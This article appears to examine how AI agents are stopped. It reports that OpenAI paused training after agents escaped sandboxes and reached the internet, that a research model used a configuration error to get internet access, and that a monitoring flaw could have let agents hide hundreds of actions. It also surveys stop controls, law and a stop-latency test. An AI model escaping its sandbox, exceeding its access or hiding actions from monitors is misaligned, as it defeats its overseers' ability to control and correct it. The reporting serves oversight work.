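OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found flaws that let them leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training and internal use of the models.

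Accounts differ on when and why the pause began. Counting back 11 days from October 1 gives September 20, but Condon dates the decision to September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed incidents involving government websites. OpenAI later gave a different cause, saying that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company may have stopped some work first and widened the pause later.

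The public must largely take OpenAI's word that the repairs were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in a pilot review earlier that year that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Such a flaw also weakens any stop mechanism that depends on a monitoring alert.

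The pause shows that a provider can halt its agents without first identifying the ones that are misbehaving. But it applied to OpenAI's internal work, so it doesn't show how quickly the company could stop its customers' runs.

### What products and the law promise

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four agents that run autonomously had none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. For some business platforms, the only documented choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A company whose invoice agent malfunctioned might have to stop its customer-support agents too.

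Staufer and colleagues didn't test the controls, so some products may have a stop button that isn't documented, and a documented stop button may leave subagents or background programs running. Some products have probably changed since the index's cutoff date.

The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The EU has postponed this requirement and the Act's logging requirements.

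Perez argues that the requirement leaves the difficult questions open, including who may stop the system and what counts as a safe state. If a high-risk system controlled equipment on several machines, a button that ended only the system's loop could leave that equipment in a dangerous condition. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may resume.

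Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that the system wasn't stopped in about 80% of them. Where someone could have stopped an agentic system but didn't, the missing element was mostly technical capacity, whereas for informational and economic harms it was mostly legal or institutional. These results are rough because two language models coded the incidents. Still, they suggest that a legal duty to stop agents would achieve little without working controls.

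### How long a stop takes

The published times measure how long people take to respond, not how long a stop takes to reach every process and device. AISI says its staff stopped all their test runs within an hour of the first security flag. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes OpenAI's response targets. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. When an alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, its teams should pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

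Under those targets, an agent could continue for an hour before anyone pressed stop. At one action every ten seconds, that would be 360 actions. Even if the stop button works perfectly, the agent therefore still needs automatic limits on spending, network access and deletion.

A team can use a harmless task to measure how long its agent takes to stop. The agent starts a subagent and a background program. These two and every connected device each write the time to a separate log once a second. Someone then presses stop and compares the time of the press with the last entry in each log. The team should repeat the test with one device offline and with the harness's server killed just after the stop, then check an hour later for anything that has restarted.
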